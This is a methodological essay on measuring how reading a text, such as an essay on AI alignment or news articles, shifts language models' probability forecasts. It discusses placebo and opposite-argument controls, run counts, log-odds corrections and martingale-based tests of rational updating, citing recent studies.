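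Telling the models to evaluate the material critically reduced the shift from accounts of failure by about 37% but slightly increased the shift from accounts of success. Even with no passage, the instruction lowered the share of less cautious choices from about 43% to 34%, and part of the reduction in the shift came from this lower starting point. In an alignment test, an instruction to read critically could likewise make the shift smaller by changing the forecast made without the essay. The researcher should therefore report the forecasts with and without the essay, as well as the difference between them.

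### News and the accuracy of forecasts

Experiments with news can show whether a text makes a model's forecasts more accurate, because researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) took 150 yes-or-no questions from forecasting sites, 25 in each of six domains, about events after the models' training data ended. Four models answered each question with no news and then with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created.

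The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and for GPT-5 alone.

| Domain | Four models, no news | Four models, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

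News improved forecasts in finance and sports but hurt them in technology and entertainment. Average accuracy across all six domains fell slightly, from 64% to 62%. We shouldn't read too much into the result for any one domain, because each has only 25 questions, so a single answer changes a model's score by four points.

The differences between the models may matter more. With news, GPT-5 didn't get worse in any domain, and its total rose from 94 correct answers out of 150 to 99. The other three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) all got fewer right. GPT-5's gain is small, but it suggests that news doesn't always make forecasts worse and may do less harm in more recent models.

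Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but these are unreliable. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, without saying whether the confidence referred to the chosen answer or to "yes". Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, its score could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, because a forecast on the correct side of 0.50 scores at most 0.25 and any other forecast scores at most 1. A test on alignment questions should ask for the probability that the answer is yes.

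Karkar and Chopra describe three ways that news turned a model's correct answers into wrong ones. The first is recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest reports. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, the model reasoned that the index was near a level it had struggled to pass and answered no. After reading several days of headlines about record highs, the model answered yes.

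Models also anchored on rumours. One model first answered no when asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, citing the obstacles to such a policy. It changed its answer after reading headlines that an increase was "likely", though no government had put one into effect.

In the third case, the news changed how the model interpreted the question, which was whether applications to MATS would open in March. The model initially took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered yes. The search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same acronym, and the model answered no because registration for the show opens much earlier.

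These are hand-picked examples, and Karkar and Chopra don't say how common each problem was. All three could easily affect forecasts about alignment. An essay might focus on last month's incident or repeat a company's hopes for next year. Drifting definitions are the most worrying, since an essay might use "alignment" to mean only getting chatbots to follow instructions. Stating the resolution criteria both before and after the essay might help.

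When news improves forecasts, it may do so mainly by supplying the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a small forecasting model called EF-8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when it didn't. Some of the gap may exist because events that appear in the news beforehand are easier to predict. Still, an essay on alignment can't contain the answer to a question about 2040, so a model that uses news well may not use an essay as well.

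### What makes a model trust a text

Individual articles strongly influence models' forecasts. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that one invented news article in the prompt reversed most of the forecasts that opposed it in all five frontier models they tested. Genuine articles changed forecasts about a third as often. The invented articles had an advantage because a model had written each one to support a particular answer. In this respect, a persuasive essay resembles them more than ordinary news does.

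The publisher's name may not matter much. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), articles moved a small model's forecasts equally far whether they were attributed to major news agencies or obscure websites. Shapira and colleagues, however, found that apparently credible sources had a stronger effect on frontier models.

The style of a source seems to matter a great deal. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company would keep. Each model then had to give its own estimate. One of the sources was an analyst, who presented the same figure in several ways:

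- with no explanation
- with a sensible method, either alone or with valid statistics
- with the same sensible method and impossible statistics
- with an impressive-sounding method that didn't suit the problem

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − c) / (a − c),

where a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources' figures. The influence is 0 if the model sides with the other sources and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure.

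In the customer example, the impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. The standard error for a sample of that size is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points. The interval should therefore be about 3.5 points wide, almost 60 times as wide as the one the analyst gave.

The models gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones. When all the other sources disagreed with the analyst, the analyst's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. For GPT-5.4, it was 0.58 and 0.48. Across the models, adding impossible statistics to a sensible method increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. An analyst who used an unsuitable method had very little influence, so the models did respond to whether the analysis sounded right for the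 problem.

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the analyst's claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and even when they did, they often sided with the analyst. The models had more trouble with subtler errors, and rarely noticed an impossibly small p-value in a marketing example even when they reviewed it on its own.

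Pradhan and Goley added warnings to the prompt. A general instruction to think critically made almost no difference. Telling the models to check whether the statistics were consistent worked better, but it also made them rely less on valid statistics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then discounted valid and impossible statistics about equally. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but that seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.5. The instruction lowered the influence of impossible statistics on that model by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05.

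On alignment questions, an essay with precise survey figures and a description of the method could therefore shift a forecast further than one that makes the same argument in plain language, even if the figures are wrong. A researcher could test this with two versions of an essay that are identical except that one contains impossible statistics. If both produce the same shift, the model probably isn't checking the numbers. The size of the effect might differ from that in the workplace chat, where three other sources always gave competing estimates, because an essay is often the only source in the prompt.

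### Memory against context

A text also competes with what the model learned in training. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements, for example that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked them about the same facts. A model could answer from memory (Warsaw) or from the prompt (London).

All 31 models followed the prompt more often when it made the false claim in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens instead of a single sentence, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. Extra length alone had no consistent effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues kept the single sentence and added an unrelated paragraph about plant cells, one model's rate of following the prompt rose from 29% to 93%, but another's fell by 39 points. This suggests that a coherent essay will usually influence a model more than a bare statement of its conclusion.

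The wording of the final question made an even larger difference. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the last line began with "Of course". A small change to the question after an essay could therefore determine whether the model uses the essay.

These tests used facts with short, definite answers, and the models had to respond without reasoning at length. Models have no memorized fact about whether researchers will solve alignment before 2040, but they do seem to have memorized other people's estimates of the risk from AI, as Kauk's cluster of answers around 10% suggests. An essay about p(doom) may therefore shift a model's forecast less than an equally persuasive essay about solving alignment by a particular date, because the model may stay close to the familiar number.

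Larger models relied more on memory in this study, but other evidence suggests that the newest models may not be the hardest to influence. AIhub reports that more capable models often changed their political views more after reading, and in Zheng and colleagues' tests of workplace decisions, all three closed models shifted more than any of the five open ones. The type of question may explain the difference. A larger model is more likely to have memorized the capital of Poland, but memorized facts don't settle whether to support rent control or how likely researchers are to solve alignment.

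## Separating the text's effect from noise and from the act of reading

A model's forecast on an alignment question can rise from 0.20 to 0.35 after it reads an essay, even if the essay's argument had little effect. The model might have given a higher number on a second run, or after reading any long text on the subject. Comparing answers with and without the essay can't rule out either possibility, so a researcher has to ask the same question under several more conditions.

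### Six conditions

The table lists the six versions of the prompt and the comparison that makes each one useful.

| Condition | What the model reads first | Compare with | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | Nothing | A second batch of the same runs | Noise |
| Placebo text | A text of similar length and topic that argues for neither answer | No text | Reading about the subject moves the forecast |
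| Source text | The essay | Placebo text | Something particular to the essay moves it |
| Opposite text | An equally good essay for the other answer | Source text | The side the text takes matters |
| No conclusion | The essay without the sentences that state its answer | Source text | The model partly follows the stated answer |
| Other author | The essay under a different name | Source text | The model gives weight to who wrote it |

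The question, instructions, resolution criteria and stated date stay the same throughout, and every run starts a new conversation. It also helps to mix the conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that an unmodified model's scores on a behaviour test varied by up to about three percentage points between servers. If all the runs with the essay used one server and all the runs without it used another, a gap like that could be mistaken for an effect of the essay.

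These comparisons match the three explanations of a shift only loosely. The placebo text controls for attention to the subject in general, but not for an essay's emphasis on failures or successes. Removing the conclusion or changing the author mainly tests compliance. No single comparison can show that the essay informed the model, but this explanation becomes more likely if the shift is larger than the placebo's and persists without the conclusion.

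### Noise and neutral articles

Lu and Zhang's study of how slanted news articles move forecasts is the best published example of this kind of measurement. They used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, 15% of which had resolved yes. They built three forecasters on small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each forecaster read ordinary news about a question, answered five times and took the median.

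Lu and Zhang first ran each forecaster twice, changing only the random seed. For the plain version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the two forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of them crossed 0.50. This is the noise floor, the amount forecasts differ when the same prompt is rerun. Without the repeat run, a researcher could have mistaken those changes for effects of a text.

They then added five articles to the news for each question. In one condition the articles were neutral, and in the others a language model had written them to support yes or no. The net shift is the shift with the slanted articles minus the shift with the neutral ones.

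| Forecaster | Neutral articles | Articles for yes | Articles for no | Net shift, yes | Net shift, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.036 | +0.215 | −0.097 | +0.179 | −0.133 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, cautious prompt | +0.070 | +0.290 | −0.077 | +0.221 | −0.147 |
| Hermes 3 8B | +0.029 | +0.157 | – | +0.127 | – |

The neutral articles raised the average forecast in all three cases. An increase of 0.036 is larger than noise would typically produce in an average, even though it is below the noise floor of 0.06. The noise floor is the typical size of a change on one question, in either direction. Over 500 questions these changes mostly cancel, so noise of that size would typically move the average by no more than about 0.003.

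Subtracting the placebo also corrects the comparison between articles for yes and articles for no. In the first row, their net shifts are much closer than their raw shifts, where the shift for yes is more than twice the shift for no (0.215 against 0.097).

However, the neutral articles may not all have been neutral. Lu and Zhang print the start of one, for a question about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent. It reports subpoenas and missed reserve requirements, which point towards yes. If many of the neutral articles leaned towards yes, the table understates the net shift towards yes and overstates the net shift towards no.

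The effect sizes may not carry over to current models, since all three models tested had worse Brier scores than a forecaster that always answered 0.15. The effect of reading could also be larger in an alignment test, where the baseline is an empty prompt, because the baseline here already included ordinary news. Qwen's average forecast was 0.33 with no news and 0.49 with ordinary news.

### Writing a placebo text

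A placebo has to be about as long as the essay. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) tested whether relevant sections of law helped small models answer legal questions. The irrelevant text in its first control was only a quarter as long as the relevant sections, so the researchers rebuilt it. For Llama 3.2 3B in Bangla, the estimated benefit of the relevant law was 8.1 points compared with no text but only 2.9 compared with irrelevant text of the same length. For the 1B version, the two estimates were close, at 4.5 and 4.0. The effect of simply reading a text can therefore differ a lot between models, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

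A placebo text needs to match more than the length of the text being tested. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with a neutral text, repeated until it matched their length. This controls well for length, but a page of repeated text is very different from an essay. Fouilhé and colleagues' tests suggest that coherence matters too, so a better placebo would be a readable history of alignment research that takes no position on whether anyone will succeed.

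A control text can match the original even more closely. In one of Kaplan's experiments, the prompt contained 100 earlier exchanges about medicine in the same format, with correct answers in one condition and subtly harmful answers in another. The harmful answers caused little or no change in how self-interested the model's later answers were, in a comparison that could detect a change of 2.5 percentage points. Researchers can make a similar control for an essay by keeping its structure and examples but rewriting the argument so that it reaches no conclusion.

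Whoever writes the placebo should ask readers who don't know its purpose which answer it favours. Using several placebos also makes the result depend less on any one text's accidental slant.

A placebo can also keep a researcher from overestimating a text's effect. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two models made judgements with no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one, and their average confidence was 3.81, 3.90 and 3.95. The placebo alone raised confidence by 0.09, so without that condition a researcher might have attributed the whole rise of 0.14 to the content of the real explanations. Differences this small could easily be noise, however.

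Another option is to keep the text and change the question. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) measured how English-language news affects forecasts about the war in Ukraine. The news pushed forecasts towards Russian territorial gains, and 64% to 72% of those shifts were wrong. It did not make forecasts about diplomacy worse, which suggests that the errors came from how the news covered the fighting rather than from the extra reading. Similarly, a researcher could give a model an essay on alignment and then ask it about a football tournament. If that forecast also changes, the essay has some general effect on the model's forecasts.

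### The opposite argument, the conclusion and the author

If an optimistic essay and a pessimistic one both raise the forecast, the model is probably responding to the subject rather than the arguments. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) made a similar comparison. The researchers supplied text that linked one end of a range of conditions to higher life satisfaction, then switched the ends. The pattern in the predictions reversed in every model, while a placebo, unrelated text in a similar style, produced no such pattern. Claude's predictions also followed the text, but the effect was too small to distinguish from the placebo's.

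The opposite text also gives a second estimate of the effect of reading. If the two essays shift the forecast by a and b, their shared effect is (a + b)/2 and the effect of taking a side is (a − b)/2. For the plain version of Qwen in Lu and Zhang's experiment, the shared effect is (0.215 − 0.097)/2 = 0.059 and the effect of taking a side is (0.215 + 0.097)/2 = 0.156. The shared effect is larger than the placebo's 0.036, perhaps because the articles for yes were more persuasive than those for no. Two essays on alignment are also unlikely to be equally persuasive, so this estimate should supplement the placebo rather than replace it.

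Removing an essay's conclusion shows how much the model relies on being told the answer. An essay that ends "so I put the chance at 70%" provides a number that a model might copy without following the argument. If the forecast no longer shifts once that sentence is removed, the argument had little effect. A shift that remains isn't proof that the argument caused it, because a model can usually tell which way an essay leans without its last paragraph, so it helps to also test a version that contains only the conclusion. Geng and colleagues' masking test was similar to removing the conclusion, but it removed sentences related to the question whether or not they stated an answer.

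Comparing forecasts with and without a passage can reveal an influence that doesn't show in the model's written reasoning, so reading the reasoning is a poor substitute for this test. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* took news articles out of the prompt one at a time and also reran the original prompts as a control. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the forecast by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it did between reruns of the original prompt. The study averaged only three replies per prompt, so some of the 460 changes are probably noise.

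The evidence on changing the author is mixed. Lu and Zhang's forecasters shifted by nearly the same amount under three kinds of publisher label (+0.215, +0.212 and +0.214). However, they condensed each article into bullet points before forecasting and may have dropped the publisher's name, so the result doesn't settle whether the name matters.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that attributing a statement to a source sometimes had a large effect on models' agreement with it. They asked four models to rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements, each under ten attributions. When statements about international relations were attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement was about 24 points lower than with no attribution, while o3-mini's was less than 3 points lower. In one case, DeepSeek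 Reasoner rejected a statement supporting Taiwanese independence because it expected a Chinese author to hold the opposite view.

An essay on alignment could produce a similar reaction if it were attributed to the head of an AI company. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since who holds a view can be evidence. Attributing the essay to the user tests compliance more directly, because agreeing with the essay then means agreeing with the user.

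### Subtracting the placebo in log-odds

Suppose a model's average forecast is 0.20 with no text, 0.26 with the placebo and 0.35 with the essay. We can compare these forecasts through their odds, p/(1 − p):

- With no text, the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
- With the placebo, they are 0.26/0.74 = 0.351, which is 1.41 times as high.
- With the essay, they are 0.35/0.65 = 0.538, which is 2.15 times as high.

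Dividing the essay's factor by the placebo's gives a net factor of 2.15/1.41 = 1.53, or 0.77 − 0.34 = 0.43 in log-odds. The placebo accounts for about 44% of the total log-odds shift, so without it a researcher would have credited the essay with nearly twice its net effect. The net factor raises the original forecast from 0.20 to about 0.28 (odds of 0.25 × 1.53 = 0.383). It would raise a forecast of 0.80 to 0.86.

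The net factor is the odds with the essay divided by the odds with the placebo (0.538/0.351), so the forecast without a text cancels out. Measuring the placebo's effect still requires that forecast. The calculation assumes that the effects of reading and of the argument add up in log-odds, which is only approximately true if the model attends to a one-sided essay differently from a neutral one.

Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% cause trouble because their log-odds are infinite. The simplest solution is to average the probabilities over all the runs in a condition, then convert the average to log-odds. If each forecast is converted before averaging, a single reply of 0% could make the whole result meaningless.

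### How many runs

The 0.35 and 0.26 in this example are averages, and each has its own error. Suppose individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs and the researcher runs each condition 20 times. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is then

√(0.10²/20 + 0.10²/20) = 0.032,

or about 0.03. Kaplan uses a standard rule to convert this into the smallest effect a test can reliably find: to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 0.09, exactly the gap between the essay and the placebo. Twenty runs would be just enough. To detect a gap of 0.05, the researcher would need 63 runs per condition.

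A standard deviation of 0.10 is probably cautious for current models. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a forecasting system built on GPT-5.4 answered 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket five times each, and its answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.041. With that much variation, 20 runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.04. Forecasts about alignment may vary more than forecasts about events a few weeks away, so it makes sense to measure the spread in a small pilot first.

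Forecasting systems often use fewer runs. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) settled on ten forecasts per question after finding that accuracy improved little beyond a handful. Ten runs is sensible for making one good forecast, but detecting a small difference between two averages requires more.

Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the essay had no effect. If the measured shift is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.032, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.06, so the true shift is probably no larger than 0.06 in either direction.

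### Why more runs can't replace more questions

With enough runs, a researcher can measure almost exactly how far an essay moves one model's answer to one question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that the noise between runs is the only noise that matters if we care only about the particular questions tested. But the essay might raise the forecast for "solved before 2040" and do nothing for a question about the reliability of safety tests, so a researcher has to test a sample of alignment questions to make a claim about alignment forecasts in general.

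Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, τ the standard deviation of the essay's true effect between questions, R the number of runs per question in each condition, and N the number of questions. The standard error of the average shift is

√[(τ² + 2σ²/R)/N].

Increasing R shrinks only the second term, while increasing N shrinks both. If σ and τ are both 0.10, the precision from 400 replies per condition depends heavily on how the researcher divides them.

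| Questions | Runs per question in each condition | Standard error of the average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.023 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.013 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.009 |

How much repetition helps depends on what researchers measure. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. They calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around a model's score by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. Treating every run as an independent observation made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems.

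Wang is more positive about repetition. Comparing two models question by question on the same test cancels out much of the variation in difficulty, and most of the variation that remains is usually noise between runs. On the programming test HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. A shift is also a difference between two answers to the same question, so Wang's result is the better guide here, and repetition is worthwhile even though it can't remove τ.

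Kaplan used six paraphrases of most questions but treated each group as a single unit when calculating uncertainty, since answers to rewordings of the same question tend to be related. For the same reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors when questions are related.

A large set of predictions can cover only a modest number of separate questions. Khandoga and colleagues collected about 93,000 predictions, but their main analysis rested on 65 prediction markets about territory. Those were enough to confirm shifts of 2.4 and 1.4 percentage points in two models' forecasts. For a third model, whose forecasts moved by 0.5 points, they estimated they would have needed about 215 markets. Researchers will struggle to write even 65 independent questions about alignment, because most of the answers depend on the same few uncertainties.

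### Fixing the plan in advance

Six conditions allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. The comparisons aren't independent, since they share conditions, but a researcher who tries them all and reports the most striking one will often report noise. Khandoga and colleagues limited themselves to eight primary tests and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

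Choosing materials after seeing results causes the same problem. Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary study and kept the two that had changed most clearly. Because that choice favoured results that chance had enlarged, Kaplan wrote new questions for both. On self-interest, the measured drop was about 18 points in the preliminary test and 12 with the new questions. Someone who tries ten essays on alignment and keeps the one that moves the forecast furthest should expect the effect to shrink similarly, and should measure it again with new runs and, ideally, new questions.

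*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* reports its originally planned comparison even though the irrelevant text used as a control turned out to be too short. It reports the rebuilt control as an additional analysis, so readers can see both results and know which one came later.

The plan should also cover failed replies. Some models will decline to give a probability for an AI catastrophe, and an alarming essay could make them decline more often. The average forecast could then differ between conditions even if the essay changed none of the remaining forecasts, because different replies would be missing from each condition. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to ask again after a refusal, and report the number of refusals in each condition.

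## How far a rational forecaster should move

Enough runs can establish that an essay raised a model's forecast from 0.30 to 0.40, but not whether the model should have moved that far. A shift can make a forecast more accurate. The agents in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) revised their forecasts as they searched for information. One agent's average Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions improved from 0.200 at its first recorded forecast to 0.160 at its last, though it did not improve at every step.

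The rules of probability limit how a forecaster can revise a forecast, even before the question has an outcome, and breaking those rules is a mistake whatever the answer is.

### The expected later forecast equals the present one

Suppose a forecaster is about to read exactly one of several texts. Let A be the event in the question, P(E₁) the probability that the forecaster gives to reading text 1, and P(A | E₁) its forecast after reading that text. If A happens, it happens together with exactly one of the texts, so

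P(A) = P(E₁) × P(A | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(A | E₂) + …

A rational forecaster's forecast before reading a text equals the average of its possible forecasts after reading, weighted by how likely each text is. It therefore can't expect reading to raise or lower its forecast on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

For example, suppose a forecaster says 0.30 and is about to read one of two equally likely texts. If one text would move the forecast to 0.50, the other must move it to 0.10, because 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30. If the other text would instead leave the forecast at 0.30, the expected later forecast would be 0.40, and the forecaster should have said 0.40 at the start.

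A text that the forecaster strongly expects can't move its forecast far. If the forecast starts at 0.30 and the favourable text has a 90% chance of appearing, that text can raise it to 0.33 at most. The forecasts after the two possible texts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.30, and the forecast after the other text can't fall below zero.

Bayes' rule, the standard against which *BASIL* judges models, gives the right size for each shift:

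odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | yes) / P(text | no)

In the example, the favourable text raises the odds from 0.43 to 1. For that shift to be rational, the text must be 2.33 times as likely to appear if the answer is yes as if it is no. The existence of an essay on alignment is rarely such strong evidence, because people would write optimistic essays whether or not researchers were going to succeed, so a large shift has to be justified by what the essay contains.

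### Texts that a researcher has chosen

If a model's forecast rises every time a researcher shows it the same optimistic essay, that doesn't necessarily break the rule. The shift only has to be unpredictable from the information the forecaster had before reading, and the researcher also knows which essay is coming. Similarly, good forecasts of an event that happened will usually have risen over time, and someone who knew the outcome could have predicted that rise.

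How a text was chosen also affects how far it should move a forecaster. If a researcher would show an optimistic essay whatever the state of alignment research, the choice to show one is no evidence about that state. The forecaster should then respond only to facts it didn't know and to arguments that are better or worse than it expected. If it expected the best optimistic essay to make a stronger case, reading that essay could reasonably make it less optimistic.

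A prompt usually doesn't explain how the text in it was chosen. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by telling the model that a coin toss will choose between an optimistic essay and a pessimistic one. A single pair of essays still can't prove an error, because both might be more hopeful than expected. Over many pairs and questions, such surprises should roughly cancel out.

Lu and Zhang's experiment with slanted news articles comes close to this design. Their plain Qwen forecaster's forecasts rose more after articles arguing for yes than they fell after articles arguing for no. If it had assigned the two sets equal probability, its initial forecasts should have been about 0.06 higher. A forecaster that knew a language model had written the articles to order should have ignored both sets.

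### Texts the model met in training

If an essay was in a model's training data, reading it again arguably should not shift the model's forecasts at all. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) gives the formal version of this argument. Once a forecaster is certain of some evidence B, P(B) = 1, so P(A | B) = P(A) and taking B into account again does not change the probability of A.

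The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this in 1980 as an objection to Bayesian accounts of science, because scientists do count old evidence in favour of new theories. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it, but they still counted the anomaly as support for the theory.

*Logical Induction* (2016), which studies reasoning with limited computation, suggests why a model might reasonably change its forecast after reading an essay that was already in its training data. A perfect Bayesian reasoner has already weighed every hypothesis against all its evidence, so old evidence can't make any of them more likely. Humans have trouble thinking of good hypotheses, and when they find one, facts they have known for years can count in its favour. A language model likewise can't work out everything that follows from its training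 data before it answers a one-line question, so the essay may contain an argument that the model would accept but wouldn't have found. The model may also remember only the gist of the essay, in which case some of the evidence is new to it.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of some shift, but it doesn't justify a shift of any size.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) accepts that known facts can support a new theory, but warns that people who fit a theory to those facts may overestimate how well it predicts them. An essayist who knows the history of AI can likewise pick a story that fits that history.

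A forecaster with limited computation should still avoid predictable shifts. If a model can tell from an essay's title that it is optimistic, and can foresee that reading it will raise its forecast to 0.50, it should raise the forecast as soon as it sees the title. Researchers can check this by giving the model only the title and author, then asking for its current forecast and the forecast it expects to make after reading the essay. They can also paste the essay in twice. The second copy contains nothing new, so any further shift is a mistake.

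### The Martingale Score

One shift on one question can't reveal a predictable pattern, so He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for patterns across many questions. They fitted a straight line to the relationship between each forecast and the shift that followed it:

shift = β₀ + M × earlier forecast + error

The Martingale Score is the slope M, which should be zero for a rational forecaster. If M is 0.05, the average change to a forecast of 0.80 is 0.03 higher than the average change to a forecast of 0.20. High forecasts then tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

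The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in three domains: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and decisions on whether to accept conference papers. A separate GPT-4o judge read the models' reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1.

With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These slopes are for a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero, which is consistent with a theorem that debate forms a martingale under certain assumptions.

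On forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. That suggests the slope measures something useful, although a judge can rate only what a model has written so far. If a model hedges at first and states its view later, the slope will be positive even if its probability never changed. The experiment focused on how models reason by themselves, and He and colleagues leave the question of how models respond to new outside evidence for later work.

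Researchers testing source texts should report the average shift as well as the slope, because the slope can miss an important kind of error. An essay that raised every forecast by 0.10 would produce a slope of zero, because the shift wouldn't depend on the starting forecast.

Noise causes a different problem, which Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out how to correct. A forecast that comes out too high by chance will probably be lower next time, even if the text had no effect. For a rational forecaster, the measured slope will be about

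−σ² / (V + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the underlying forecasts between questions. If the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.20, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.20, much further from zero than the averages He and colleagues found. This bias is negative, so it can't explain their positive slopes.

A researcher can avoid the bias by running the no-text condition in two batches, using one batch to calculate the shift and the other as the earlier forecast. The noise in the two batches is independent, so the expected slope for a rational forecaster is zero.

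A model can also break the martingale rule when it has nothing new to read. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while keeping their earlier answers in the context. The probabilities drifted at first, for about five answers in one example, and then settled. Starting the sequence with answers from separate runs reduced the drift.

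Predictions that settled down weren't necessarily well calibrated. On a set of common-sense questions, starting Llama 3.1 8B with five such answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 78%, but also raised its calibration error from 0.13 to 0.20. The martingale property is necessary for rational updating, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration.

### Excess movement

Akke and colleagues also used a test from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, which compares how much forecasts move with how much uncertainty the movement removes. For a yes-or-no question, we can measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.50 and zero when the forecaster is certain. If p₀ is the present forecast, p₁ is the later one and E means the expected value, the martingale rule gives

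E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)].

On average, the squared movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. In the earlier example, the forecast moves from 0.30 to either 0.50 or 0.10, so the squared movement is 0.04 in both cases. Uncertainty starts at 0.21 and ends at either 0.25 or 0.09. The average of those two values is 0.17, so the average reduction is also 0.04.

Excess movement is the average squared movement minus the average reduction in uncertainty. A positive value indicates over-reaction and a negative value indicates entrenchment. A forecaster that goes from 0.30 to 0.60 and back has a total squared movement of 0.18 but is no more certain than when it started. One such swing could be bad luck, but a forecaster that swings like this regularly is reacting too strongly to what it reads.

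Noise also inflates this measure, by 2σ² per step. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.10, that adds 0.02 for single forecasts but only 0.001 for averages of 20 runs. Akke and colleagues tested their correction on a simulated agent that updated perfectly. The correction reduced the agent's measured excess movement from 0.024, which looked like over-reaction, to −0.001, which was indistinguishable from zero.

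They then had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds. Another model estimated the five models' beliefs from their reasoning. Even after the correction, the models over-reacted to new results at every step. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. The same happened when the prompt hid the experiments' subject.

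This is compatible with the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because their models mostly reasoned from what they already had, while these models kept receiving new data. Reading an essay is more like receiving data, so over-reaction seems the more likely error. But an essay presents arguments rather than measurements, and models may treat the two differently.

### Comparing models with a human crowd

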